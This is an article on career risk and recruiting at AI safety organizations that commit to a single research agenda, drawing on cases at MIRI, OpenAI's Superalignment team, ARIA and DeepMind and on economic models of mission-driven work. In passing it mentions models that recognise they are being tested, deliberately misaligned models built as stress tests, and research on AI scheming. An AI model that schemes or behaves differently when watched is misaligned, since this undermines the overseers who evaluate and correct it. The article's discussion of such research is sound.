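# Career risk and recruiting in AI safety organizations that bet on one research agenda

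## What do researchers stake when their organization bets on one agenda?

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep future AI systems from causing large, unintended harm. People in the field usually describe that work by research agenda, which is a connected set of questions and methods with an argument for why answering the questions would make AI safer. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey of the field by Arb Research, sorts a year's papers and posts under dozens of agendas, from filtering training data to having AI systems debate each other.

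The daily work on two agendas can have very little in common. Agent foundations is mathematics and philosophy. Its researchers try to define precisely what an agent is, what it means for a system to optimize for something, and how an ideal reasoner would choose, because they expect plans for aligning very capable AI to need those definitions. They write proofs and essays and need little equipment. Interpretability is closer to laboratory science. A trained neural network produces tens of thousands of numbers on the way to an answer, with no record of what they mean. Researchers run experiments to find out which parts of the network compute what, which takes programming skill, processing power and access to the model's internals. Few people trained in one of these fields could move straight into a job in the other.

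Agendas also differ in how coherent they are. The Arb survey puts Anthropic's work on circuits (groups of components inside a network that jointly carry out a computation) at the coherent end. At the other end is iterative alignment, the routine work of nudging a model by optimizing its output. The survey roughly estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, and it has no leader, so no single memo could end it. An agenda with a name and a handful of leaders is easier to stop, though it is also easier to explain to a recruit.

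A single-agenda organization has most of its research staff working on one agenda, and can be a whole nonprofit or a self-contained team inside a larger employer. A multi-agenda organization runs several at once and can move people between them. Small specialist groups are probably becoming more common. *A genealogy of AI safety*, one person's compilation of 323 dated events up to June 2026, counts a record 24 new organizations in 2024 and describes a wave of specialist groups with one to five people each. However, the compiler covered recent years in more detail than early ones, which may partly explain the record.

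### Who can end the bet

In a small nonprofit, the director and the board decide whether to continue the agenda. Often the founder wrote it, in which case it can end because one person changes their mind. Donors can also end it indirectly, since a group with one theme and few reserves may not survive the loss of a main funder.

In a large laboratory, executives who also have products, budgets and rivals to consider can decide what happens to a safety team. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* recounts that the company dissolved the team in May 2024, after both co-leads had left. In 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one vice-president. The staff of those teams did not make either decision. Chief Research Officer Mark Chen argued in a memo that integration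 would give safety work an earlier role in decisions about models. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay a product.

A team's own lead can also change its agenda. Over 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, which tries to recover a network's full internal workings, and toward problems where it could check progress against practical tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes this as the team's own strategic choice. The team kept its name and its lead, Neel Nanda.

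When a funder bets a programme on one agenda, researchers at many employers are exposed at once. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, backs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which set out to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour. One part of it, Technical Area 2, was to develop the machine learning the plan required. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered one entity an £18 million grant, about 30% of the programme's money, to host the whole research agenda for that area. ARIA had already paid up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals.

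In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple describes how ARIA cancelled the grant without choosing a winner. Close to the application deadline, he told a colleague and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not select no team, because he now expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the capabilities the grant was meant to fund. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision on a call. Three or four people settled the matter in what sounds like two conversations. Dalrymple says that stopping had not occurred to him as an option until then, so applicants could hardly have foreseen it.

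People elsewhere in the programme fared better. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* records that existing applications projects would run to their scheduled end, with extensions possible for a few, although ARIA dropped the follow-on call they might have applied to. When Dalrymple later moved to an advisory role, ARIA told the teams building its mathematical tools that their contracts, funding and objectives would not change. A signed contract protected people from the change of plan, at least until it expired, but those hoping to apply for the next round had no such protection.

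### Skills, reputation and position

A researcher who joins a single-agenda organization stakes their skills, reputation and position on it. Some of the skills they learn will be transferable, such as designing a clean experiment, but others will be specific to the agenda and much less useful elsewhere. Their reputation is what people outside the organization believe about their ability and judgement, and the public record they base that on. Their position includes the job itself, salary, colleagues, compute and, for some, a visa that depends on the employer.

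The losses grouped under "career risk" don't always happen together. OpenAI disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, in early 2026 but kept its seven employees and moved them to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The case offers little evidence about research skills, though, because the team's job was to promote the company's stated mission, which is not a research agenda in the sense used here.

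Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team kept their positions when the team changed direction, but the value of some of their knowledge changed. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, to explain the change. In that work, the simple method of steering the model by altering its internal activations was more effective than complex methods. If that holds generally, a researcher who spent two years perfecting an elaborate decomposition technique has lost part of the benefit of that work. The habit of experimenting on a network's internals and checking the result is still as useful as before, maybe more so.

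The teams that ARIA paid to write proposals are close to the reverse case. The cancellation did not affect what they knew or reflect on their proposals, but they lost the prospect of a position. For a group formed around that one grant, this may have been the only position on offer. ARIA's announcements cover contracts and calls for proposals but don't report where the team members went.

None of these cases shows a researcher losing their reputation while keeping their skills and position, but it could happen. At an organization that keeps its results private, a researcher can earn a good salary and learn a great deal without adding to their public record, and the gap becomes visible only when they apply somewhere else.

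How much losing a position hurts a researcher depends on their outside option, the best job or grant they could get if they left now, and this varies greatly between agendas. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has authors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, EleutherAI, FAR AI, METR, Harvard and MIT, among others. Someone who leaves one of those employers has several more to try, although an author list shows only where people with the skill already work, not who is hiring. The market for agent foundations researchers is smaller. The Arb survey lists 10 outputs for that agenda in the year to November 2025, against 33 for reverse-engineering of networks and 44 for sparse coding, a popular interpretability method. Those counts are rough, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and let papers appear under more than one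 heading, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the counts were off by a good deal.

### How a bet ends

A wind-down is the decision to stop or sharply cut work on an agenda, whether or not the organization survives. It usually does survive, judging by *A genealogy of AI safety*, which records 11 changes of focus and three closures. The closures are Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI's Superalignment team and a charitable fund, so only one of them is a freestanding research organization. The count is small and comes from one compiler, who could easily have missed tiny groups that folded without an announcement. Still, it suggests that researchers typically have an employer right after their agenda ends, though perhaps not one that needs them.

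An agenda can fail because its questions can't be answered or because the answers don't help. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda, one of the founding figures of mechanistic interpretability, thinks its most ambitious form is probably dead because he sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. By then, the field had grown in five years from a handful of researchers to hundreds. Many of them had presumably joined because of the vision he was giving up.

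The work may also be sound but too slow to finish by the time people expect advanced AI. ARIA's cancelled grant was a variant of this problem, because AI progress was going to deliver much of the product before a dedicated team could. ARIA retreated from its original applications for a related reason. The plan had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had proved this assumption wrong, which the funded teams could not have fixed by working harder.

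Leaders can also change their theory of impact, or how they expect the organization's work to make a difference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit most closely associated with agent foundations, did so when it turned from technical research to communications and policy. Sometimes funding stops. The FTX Future Fund, which depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. The exchange collapsed that November, payments ended, and some recipients had to return money.

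The best outcome is for companies to adopt the agenda's methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer, began as safety research and became a standard final step in building commercial language models. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds 25 preprints on it and closely related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Specialists in the technique gained a large job market, but organizations that had recruited people to work on it lost a reason to exist. Someone who joined to do safety work might find that the same skill now leads mostly to product jobs.

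An outsider, such as a hiring manager, should infer nothing about the staff from a funding collapse. The fall of FTX, for example, had no bearing on whether its grantees did good work. A change in the leadership's theory of impact is evidence about the leaders' view of the world, and an agenda that AI progress overtook is evidence about somebody's forecast. When an agenda's method is absorbed into standard practice, that reflects well on the people who developed it early but is little evidence about those who joined once it was standard.

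The end of an agenda could reflect badly on individual researchers only if the idea itself failed, and even then it is weak evidence about them. The failure bears on the judgement of whoever chose the agenda and of any senior staff who continued after the evidence had turned against it. A junior researcher who joined in the third year had much less say in those decisions. Showing that an idea does not work also takes competence, since a careless team can go on for years without finding out.

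Outsiders seldom see an agenda end only because its idea failed. Superalignment ended after its leaders left, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which suggests a dispute over priorities rather than a failed idea. Researchers later rebuilt parts of the agenda in other projects. The DeepMind team changed direction partly because it doubted the old goal and partly because it wanted to work on what matters soonest. The public explanation also usually comes from the people who made the decision, who have their own reputations to think of. A hiring manager will learn more about a researcher's ability from their code, papers and former colleagues than from how the agenda ended.

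### What nobody has counted

The obvious way to measure these risks would be to check where the staff of every AI safety group that dropped an agenda ended up one and three years later. A search that included work from 2025 and 2026 found no such dataset. *A genealogy of AI safety* tracks events and money rather than people.

The closest substitutes are studies of people who recently entered the field. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay assembled 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships and estimated that about 80% were still working in AI safety. He calls the figure directional because he produced it quickly, partly with AI tools, and judged by eye who counted as working in the field. The profiles also come from people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field disappointed have less reason to mention it. The published results don't separate alumni whose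 employer dropped its agenda from everyone else. *Where do MATS alumni go?* draws on a 2025 survey by MATS, one of the largest of these fellowships. The survey's 123 respondents were self-selected and lean heavily toward the engaged and successful.

Interviews also lean towards people entering the field. Of the 25 behind *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 18 were with experienced professionals trying to get in and 7 were with leaders and talent specialists already there. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, an essay from August 2026, argues that this pattern is general: programmes can count applications, placements and new organizations, but what happens to people afterwards is "harder to see". It cites a survey of around 80 people in AI safety and other high-impact causes, in which 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample is small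 and self-selected, and the figures do not show whether either answer was related to losing an agenda.

These gaps probably make the career risk look smaller than it is, because the researchers hurt most by a wind-down are the most likely to have left the field and stopped appearing in its surveys. Studies that follow scientists in general as they change topics find a "pivot penalty", meaning that their work has less impact the further they move from their earlier topics. Most of those scientists didn't lose their employer at the same time, so the findings apply only partly to an AI safety wind-down.

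## Why does a single clear mission attract committed researchers?

A researcher who believes in an organization's agenda may accept a lower salary to work on it. Economists study this as mission match, the extent to which a worker shares the employer's aim and its beliefs about how to achieve it. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), Besley and Ghatak built an influential model of mission match for organizations such as schools, charities and public agencies. They define a mission as anything about a project that makes some people value its success beyond the money they earn from it.

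### The price of a believer

In the simplest version of the model, a worker takes a job if the wage plus the value they place on the mission is at least as large as their outside option. For example, a hypothetical researcher who could earn $300,000 a year elsewhere and values working on the agenda at $150,000 a year would accept a wage of $150,000. If her employer then drops the agenda and she values the replacement work at only $40,000, it has to pay her $260,000 to keep her, which is 73% more, even though her ability and the market for it haven't changed.

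Ten researchers paid $150,000 each have a payroll of $1.5 million. If they require $260,000 each after a change of agenda, the same money keeps only five of them. The organization can therefore lose people it wanted to keep, even if every donor stays.

Another outcome is worse for the researcher. Suppose she has spent three years learning things that matter only to that agenda, and her outside option has fallen from 300 to 200. A salary of 160 is now enough to keep her. She keeps her job and gets a small raise, but the job and the mission together are worth 200 to her, down from 300.

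In Besley and Ghatak's model, a worker gets the mission payoff only if the project succeeds, so the 150 is the value she places on success multiplied by her estimate of its probability. A researcher who values success at 300 and gives the agenda a 50% chance has an expected payoff of 150. A colleague who cares just as much about AI safety but gives the agenda a 10% chance has an expected payoff of 30 and needs a wage of 270, which is close to the market rate. Although the two agree about the danger, their disagreement about the method makes the first researcher much less expensive to hire.

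The full model adds effort, which the employer can't observe. Effort e is also the probability that the project succeeds, and it reduces the worker's payoff by e²/2. The employer pays a fixed wage w, plus a bonus b if the project succeeds. Success also gives the worker a mission payoff θ. Her expected payoff is w + e(b + θ) − e²/2, which is highest when e = b + θ. A unit of mission payoff therefore produces as much effort as a unit of bonus, without the employer having to pay for it.

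How much bonus the employer should pay depends on the worker's alternatives:

- If her outside option u is weak and she cares about success more than the employer does, the best bonus is zero.
- If her outside option is weak but the employer values success more (call its value π), the best bonus is half the difference, (π − θ)/2.
- If her outside option is strong, the bonus is √(2(u − w)) − θ, which is the market's price minus a discount for belief.

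Machine learning researchers are probably in the last group, since commercial laboratories want the same people. In that group, effort is √(2(u − w)), which does not depend on θ, so the believer works no harder than anyone else the employer could have hired, but she costs less to employ.

The discount also depends on how many employers offer the same mission. If a second organization would pay our researcher 200 to work on the same agenda, she would get the mission value of 150 there too, so the first employer has to match the 200. Interpretability researchers have several such employers, judging by the author list of Sharkey and colleagues. A small group with its own agenda does not face that competition and can pay less, but its staff have nowhere else to do the work.

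Besley and Ghatak also find that, in their model, matches are stable only when worker and employer share a mission, because such a pair always produces more together than a pair with different missions would. More variety among employers therefore improves matches and increases effort. By this reasoning, the recent growth in small specialist AI safety groups is good for the field's output, at least while their agendas last.

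### Do researchers really accept less?

To test whether researchers accept lower pay for better working conditions, Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared job offers made to the same person, using biologists who held several at once. Comparing salaries across people would not answer the question, because able researchers tend to get both better conditions and more money. Williams (2015) describes the data in *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture slides. The main sample was 66 people with PhDs, finishing a first postdoctoral position, who had 164 offers between them. For each offer, Stern recorded the salary, whether the employer let researchers publish, how strongly it rewarded publication, and whether the recruit could continue their existing project.

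Across the whole sample, offers with more scientific freedom came with higher pay, but among offers to the same person they came with lower pay, even when Stern left out academic jobs. The sample is small, and the method assumes that employers were equally serious about each offer and that the freer jobs did not differ in other ways the survey missed. Still, comparing offers to the same person is a much better test than comparing offers to different people.

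Stern's result supports the general claim that researchers trade pay for other things they value. But the biologists gave up money for freedom, and a single-agenda organization usually offers purpose and less freedom. The result therefore suggests that an organization that dictates the research question should have to pay more. So should one that keeps its results private, as MIRI did by default in the late 2010s.

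A later model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, which Williams also covers, shows how a clear mission can reduce that cost. A scientist who is free to choose a research strategy accepts a wage R. An employer who dictates the strategy must pay R + (1 − α)z, where z is how much the scientist dislikes working on a strategy they wouldn't have chosen and α is the chance that they would have chosen the employer's anyway. With invented values of 200 for R and 100 for z, the employer must pay 210 to a scientist with an α of 0.9 and 280 to one with an α of 0.2. A well-known agenda helps an employer find scientists with a high α, who would probably have done that work anyway and will hardly notice the restriction until the employer changes the strategy.

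### What match does to effort

*Motivating Agents* (Carpenter and Gong, 2013) measured effort directly, using the 2012 US presidential election to find people with strong and opposed missions. Carpenter and Gong surveyed students about their politics in early September and began bringing them into a laboratory about two weeks later. Each student first stuffed fundraising letters for their college, which measured their speed. They were then randomly assigned to stuff and address letters to independent voters in Ohio for either the Obama or the Romney campaign. Some students got a flat wage, and others got an extra $0.50 or $1.00 for each letter.

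Students working for their own party's candidate completed 72% more letters than students working for the opponent. That comparison includes lukewarm supporters of both parties. Carpenter and Gong also compared students who cared a good deal about who won with those who didn't much mind. A match raised output by 27% relative to this neutral group, according to the paper's summary (the introduction gives 23%), and a mismatch lowered it by 43%. Paying by the letter raised output by 13% among matched students and 86% among mismatched students, which recovered more than two-thirds of the output lost to a poor match. The journal version, Carpenter and Gong (2016), has the same broad conclusions.

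The neutral group is the more useful comparison for a wind-down, because a researcher whose agenda ends seldom has to work for something they oppose. More often they get a project they find acceptable but a bit dull. In this experiment, the neutral group produced about a fifth less than the matched group. We can't confidently apply that figure to AI research, because envelope stuffing is simple and easy to count, while a researcher may work hard on an unloved project out of curiosity or professional pride. People have also usually held their party loyalty longer than their belief in a research agenda, and are less willing to give it up.

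Gerhards (2013), in *Incentives for Motivated Agents*, recruited employees of a humanitarian nonprofit for an online experiment, a sample somewhat closer to a real mission-driven workforce. At every piece rate, they chose more effort when the project matched their mission. Gerhards also found signs that high bonuses crowd out motivation by weakening people's own reasons for doing the work. Carpenter and Gong looked for that effect and did not find it. It is therefore unclear whether a bonus would help or hurt disappointed researchers, although the 86% figure suggests that money strongly motivates people who don't believe in the work.

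These experiments measure what people do once they have a job. Carpenter and Gong assigned students at random so that nobody could choose their employer, which makes the effect on effort easier to isolate but leaves out recruiting. They describe an experiment by Fehrler and Kosfeld in which mission-motivated workers put in more effort only when firms could screen them by offering a less attractive contract. If that result carries over, a modest salary helps a mission employer find people who believe in its mission, and raising the salary would weaken that screening.

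Workers also seem to care what their employer believes. *What drives motivated agents* separates two reasons for extra effort, having the right mission and having an employer who shares it, and finds in an experiment that the second matters more. This suggests that if a founder who wrote the organization's agenda loses faith in it, the staff may lose much of their motivation even if they are allowed to continue the work.

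### OpenAI's pitch for Superalignment

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, was both a research plan and a job advertisement. It set a four-year goal of solving the core technical problems of "superintelligence alignment", which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it with a great deal of computing power. To get there, the team would develop a training method that scales, find ways to check the resulting model, and run a stress test by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its techniques could detect them.

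The company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, over the same four years. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, would make the problem his core research focus and lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Members of the existing alignment team and researchers from elsewhere in the company joined them.

The advertisement targeted people outside the field. OpenAI described alignment as fundamentally a machine learning problem and told successful researchers who had never worked on it, "this is your time to make the switch!" These recruits faced fairly little career risk, because people with a record in mainstream machine learning have other job options, and a year or two on Superalignment was unlikely to destroy them.

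In the model, talk of human extinction and of superintelligence arriving this decade raises the value of success. The compute, the deadline and the involvement of Sutskever, the chief scientist, raise the apparent chance of success. His commitment also showed applicants that someone with power in the company shared the mission, which the experiment on shared missions suggests matters a lot.

OpenAI's Superalignment team offered researchers high pay as well as a clear mission. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts the average computer science PhD stipend at roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. A graduate student who joined the team got a very large raise, so the team's ability to hire is poor evidence that a mission alone attracts researchers.

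OpenAI said that it expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially" and that success was not guaranteed. It attached no such warning to its promise of compute, which seems to have failed first. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got close to the promised 20% and instead drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. One of them said OpenAI had never settled whether the figure meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth.

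The sources are anonymous, but their account is specific and they agree with each other. If they are right, recruits had overestimated the chance of success from the beginning. Their mission value would have fallen as they learned this, well before OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. An agenda can lose much of its value to the people working on it even when its name, leaders and web page stay the same.

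### Sorting by belief

The Superalignment announcement selected for beliefs as well as ability, because the job only made sense to someone who accepted four claims: that superintelligence might come within the decade, that existing alignment methods would not scale to it, that four years of machine learning research could solve the problem, and that an automated researcher was the way to do it. If half of all qualified people accepted each claim, independently of the others, one in sixteen would accept all four. The real share is surely higher, because people who accept one of these claims tend to accept the others, but the pool is still much smaller than the number of people who could do the work.

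A low wage selects more strongly for belief in the mission. If our hypothetical employer pays 150, people join only if 150 plus the value they place on the mission at least matches their outside option. The most able candidates have the best outside options, so those who join are the strongest believers among them, and equally able people who find the agenda only promising go elsewhere. A higher wage attracts more doubters, which an employer could see as a waste of money or as a way to pay for some disagreement.

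This kind of selection also distorts what an organization can learn from its staff. Suppose a hundred well-informed researchers estimate an agenda's chance of success, and their estimates scatter around 20%. Most applicants will be those who estimated 40% or more. A new recruit may be reassured that everyone in the office finds the agenda promising, but they agree largely because the people who doubted it didn't apply. The views of people who considered the job and turned it down would be more informative, but hardly anybody collects them.

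### What the employer gives up

The smaller pool matters more when hiring experienced researchers than when hiring beginners. According to Transformer, applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as competitive as Harvard's. A group hiring beginners can therefore insist on shared beliefs. Experienced researchers from outside the field are harder to recruit, and a strongly worded mission can put them off. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics are suspicious of the alignment field in the way people are wary of a stranger trying to convert them.

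Internal criticism is the more serious loss. Transformer describes the whole AI safety field as a small community whose members often live, work and socialize together in a few cities. It argues that research therefore gathers in a few clusters and groupthink can pass for truth. It cites a paper comparing research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own, with attempts to teach apes language some fifty years ago. The paper takes the risk of scheming seriously but warns that people who already expect rogue behaviour may over-interpret ambiguous results as examples of it. This problem is more concentrated in a single-agenda organization, since anyone who doubted its premise probably never applied.

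Besley and Ghatak reach a related conclusion about changing direction. When employer and worker both care about a project, the employer's outcome depends on the sum of the employer's value, π, and the worker's value, θ. A new direction that raises π by 80 and lowers θ by 110 leaves the employer worse off, even if it looks like an obvious improvement to a director who counts only π. It can therefore be reasonable to keep an old agenda for a while after a better one appears. Hiring very committed people also makes it harder for a director to act on a change of mind. A donor who offers money on condition that the group changes its mission faces the same problem.

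Organizations can recover from such a change, but not necessarily with the same people. Besley and Ghatak expect morale and output to fall when new leadership brings a new mission, then recover as the organization finds workers who match that mission. They cite the political scientist James Q. Wilson's advice that one way to change an organization is to recruit professionals who already share the new values. That plan is sensible for the director, but it replaces the existing staff, whose reason for accepting a low wage ended with the old agenda.

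### The case for hiring believers anyway

Some work may only get done by people who already agree on why it is worth doing. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2019) described research in which years could pass between sizeable results. Its executive director, Nate Soares, said that progress had been slower than he expected and that he was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusion. But he felt a little less confused each week, and took this as a sign of steady progress. Researchers convinced that the field lacked basic concepts could accept the delay without hearing the case for the work again every few months, while those who measured progress in publications would have had good reason to leave.

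MIRI invited programmers interested in "audaciously trying to answer the deepest questions in computer science", and much of its work used Haskell, a language few machine learning teams use. It typically drew its hires and job-trial candidates from all-expenses-paid workshops that lasted four and a half days. Several days of conversation reveal more about a candidate's beliefs than an interview can, and give the candidate time to find out that the mission isn't for them.

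Hiring people who share one's premises is also faster. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently vetted applicants for a new team called Dovetail, told Transformer that he has to check a stranger from scratch, whereas with someone he already knows "it's just so much easier." This saves useful time for a team of a few people with no hiring staff. But it also favours applicants who are already in the right social circles, and equally good strangers may never be properly considered.

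Shared premises save a team time, but how useful that is depends on the premises. Researchers who agree that AI could be dangerous, and on what counts as a good proof or a clean experiment, can skip arguments that would probably not have changed anyone's work. But if they agree that their one method will succeed, they skip the argument most likely to help them discover a serious mistake.

MIRI managed this better than its reputation for a single vision might suggest. It did not expect its researchers to share one view of the problem, particularly on the mathematical side. During 2019, one of them, Abram Demski, largely gave up a traditional decision-theoretic approach for one based on learning, and he stayed at MIRI. Our invented researcher would be easier to keep at a place like that. If 100 of her 150 came from the problem and only 50 from the method, a change of method would raise the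 cost of keeping her from 150 to 200, instead of to 260 as in the original example.

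## What happened to staff when organizations dropped their agendas?

MIRI gave up very little by letting one researcher change his approach in 2019. At the end of 2020 it had to decide what to do with everyone working on its largest research programme, and in 2024 it parted with a whole team. Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, dropped two agendas in about two years and shrank from roughly 20 people to two before it grew again. The public record of these cases comes mainly from the leaders who made the decisions, though Abram Demski has given his own account of losing his job at MIRI.

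### MIRI's 2017 research programme

In 2017 MIRI started a programme to find practical foundations for AI whose reasoning people could follow. It wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the usual way to train modern AI, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network a little at a time until its outputs improve. Nobody designs the resulting system in detail, so it is hard to know why it does what it does.

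At the end of that year MIRI set out to hire about ten more research staff within two years. By December 2019 eight had joined and a ninth was due in February, which would bring the research team to 20. MIRI planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021. The newest recruits were a software engineer who had worked at Google and OpenAI, a physics and philosophy graduate who had worked at a data science startup, and a student about to finish a mathematics degree. Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell programmer who had joined in 2018, helped MIRI recruit through his contacts in functional programming and type theory, the study of formal rules for how the parts of a program may fit together.

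People with these backgrounds could probably have found well-paid programming jobs quickly. Finding another AI safety group that wanted Haskell and type theory would have been much harder, so their main risk was having to leave the field.

In its 2019 fundraiser, MIRI asked for enough money to hold 15 to 18 months of reserves, partly so that it could honor its salary commitments. Such reserves protect salaries when donations fall, but they don't help a researcher whose director stops believing in the project.

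In a December 2020 update (MIRI 2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that MIRI's project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He could not tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He also thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Anyone who had started at MIRI in February 2020 would have been there for about ten months.

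Donors had given MIRI about $6.4 million that year. It decided against a winter fundraiser, partly because of those donations and partly because it had no firm new plan to show donors. It could afford to let people stay while they worked out what to do next, which an organization that has lost its main funder usually can't.

Some of the programme's staff left for other work, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to different experiments. MIRI did not say how many people took each route or how much choice they had. It attributed the departures to its shift away from lines of work that those people "were particularly suited for". This shift left MIRI with little use for the specialized skills that had presumably made them attractive hires.

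Staying to rescue the programme meant working on something that Soares, the executive director, had just given up as his own main effort. He and many of his colleagues still had some faith in the underlying theory and thought someone might find and correct what had gone wrong, but they warned that a rescue would take time away from finding better plans. MIRI went on supporting the work at a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, so a researcher who believed in the idea could be paid to test it for another year or two. But they risked spending that time building skills that even fewer people wanted.

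When staff moved to other experiments, MIRI had not yet chosen a new direction. It was considering whether to house a variety of approaches, commit to a single new one, or build on parts of the old programme. It did not expect its next directions to resemble those popular elsewhere in the field, so even staff who kept their jobs could not count on learning skills that other employers wanted. Some also had to decide where to live, since MIRI was thinking of leaving Berkeley for good. Many of the researchers had spent the pandemic living and working together in fairly rural areas.

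MIRI's later spending suggests that a good number of people left. Spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when the team was at its largest, and fell about 30% to $5.4 million in 2022. Salaries made up most of the budget, but the 2020 figure also included the cost of moving staff during the pandemic, so the drop doesn't show exactly how many people left.

Two people who worked at MIRI in 2019 later became prominent elsewhere. Buck Shlegeris, who handled enquiries about MIRI's recruiting workshops, was running Redwood by mid-2021, and Evan Hubinger went to Anthropic. Their careers show that working at MIRI did not rule out a later career in AI safety, but neither is a clear example of someone who lost their agenda in 2020. Hubinger had been publishing his own, more conventional research, and MIRI's updates mention Shlegeris mainly for recruiting and public talks. Their cases therefore provide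 little evidence about the engineers who joined to build something in Haskell.

MIRI survived by changing its purpose. At the end of 2025, it had about seven people working on communications and a separate governance team, and it did little technical alignment research.

### MIRI's Agent Foundations team

The 2020 announcement did not end MIRI's work on agent foundations, which had been its main focus from 2013 until the newer programme began. In the same update, MIRI named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of the year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a way to describe agency without assuming where an agent stops and its surroundings begin. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses under consideration. Someone doing this kind of work could reasonably have concluded from the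 update that the failure was in other people's research.

By 2024 the Agent Foundations team included Garrabrant, Demski and others. They had more to lose from a wind-down than a programmer did, because few other employers worked in their subject.

In June 2024 MIRI announced in its newsletter that the team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it inside MIRI. As AI systems improved, both became more pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results in time, and they turned to other priorities. MIRI did not claim to have found anything wrong with the mathematics, and it praised the team for "stellar work over the years".

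There had been some warning. In 2023 MIRI decided that it would probably put policy and communications ahead of research, because it thought technical work was unlikely to succeed in time and governments had become more willing to listen. But in its strategy update at the start of 2024, MIRI still planned to continue its alignment research programmes and expand the research team. One person at MIRI dissented in the same update, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength over the longer term and that its agent foundations experience could support work on safety standards. An outsider could reasonably have expected cuts, but it was harder to foresee that the whole team would end within six months.

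Before settling on a split, MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group under fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and administers money for a group that has no legal entity of its own. MIRI already had this arrangement with AI Impacts. MIRI could have spent the team's funding only on the team, which presumably would have had to raise most of it. Sponsorship would still have saved the researchers from arranging payroll and charitable status while they looked for money. MIRI did not explain in detail why it rejected the idea, and its announcement did not mention severance pay.

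Some readers were puzzled that MIRI would not at least sponsor the team. MIRI wanted governments to halt the race to superintelligence, and one purpose of a halt would be to gain time for problems like those the team was working on. Someone at MIRI, who personally thought it was good that the research existed, replied that the leadership no longer had enough hope in it to want to support it. The team lost its employer, though the leadership's position was consistent and the team might even have agreed with parts of it.

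Demski was one of them. In August, he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet secured any funding (*Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski, 2024). In the first half of the year, much of his research time had gone to the discussions that led to the decision, and later to grant applications and a job search. MIRI still employed him for most of that time, so he did some of his searching while on salary. That is better than a sudden dismissal, but a researcher can still lose months of research time during a wind-down before losing any pay.

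People inside and outside MIRI advised him to continue roughly the same research, and he planned to. His main programme is about when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties such as safety or, more broadly, when one intelligence can trust another. He also hoped to work more openly, because secretive research at MIRI had left him feeling somewhat burned out. The advice may well have been right about where he could contribute most, but some of it came from people at the organization that had just stopped funding this work, and he would have to find new funding himself.

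He set up a page on Patreon, where supporters pledge a monthly sum, but did not expect it to become his main income. The highest level was at first $50 a month. One reader suggested adding a level of $10,000 a month to cover the cost of a full alignment researcher, which would take 200 people at $50 to match. Someone signed up at $500 a month soon after he offered that level, but he would have needed 20 such people to reach $10,000.

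### The search for a new home

One supporter of agent foundations research drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision not to keep the team, arguing that the research could become critical once AI systems could help with it and that someone should keep it ready until then. After talking with the team, the supporter dropped the letter and concluded that a separate institution would be healthier. The researchers could raise their own money, control their own budget and choose their own agenda, without working inside an organization that had lost hope in their work. Another argument for separating was that donors who disliked MIRI's politics might still fund mathematics.

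This argument has some merit. The experiment on shared missions suggests that people may work less hard for an employer who doubts the mission, and a team that stayed at MIRI might have faced the same decision again a year later. But these arguments compare MIRI with an independent institution that didn't exist yet, and the researchers needed an income in July.

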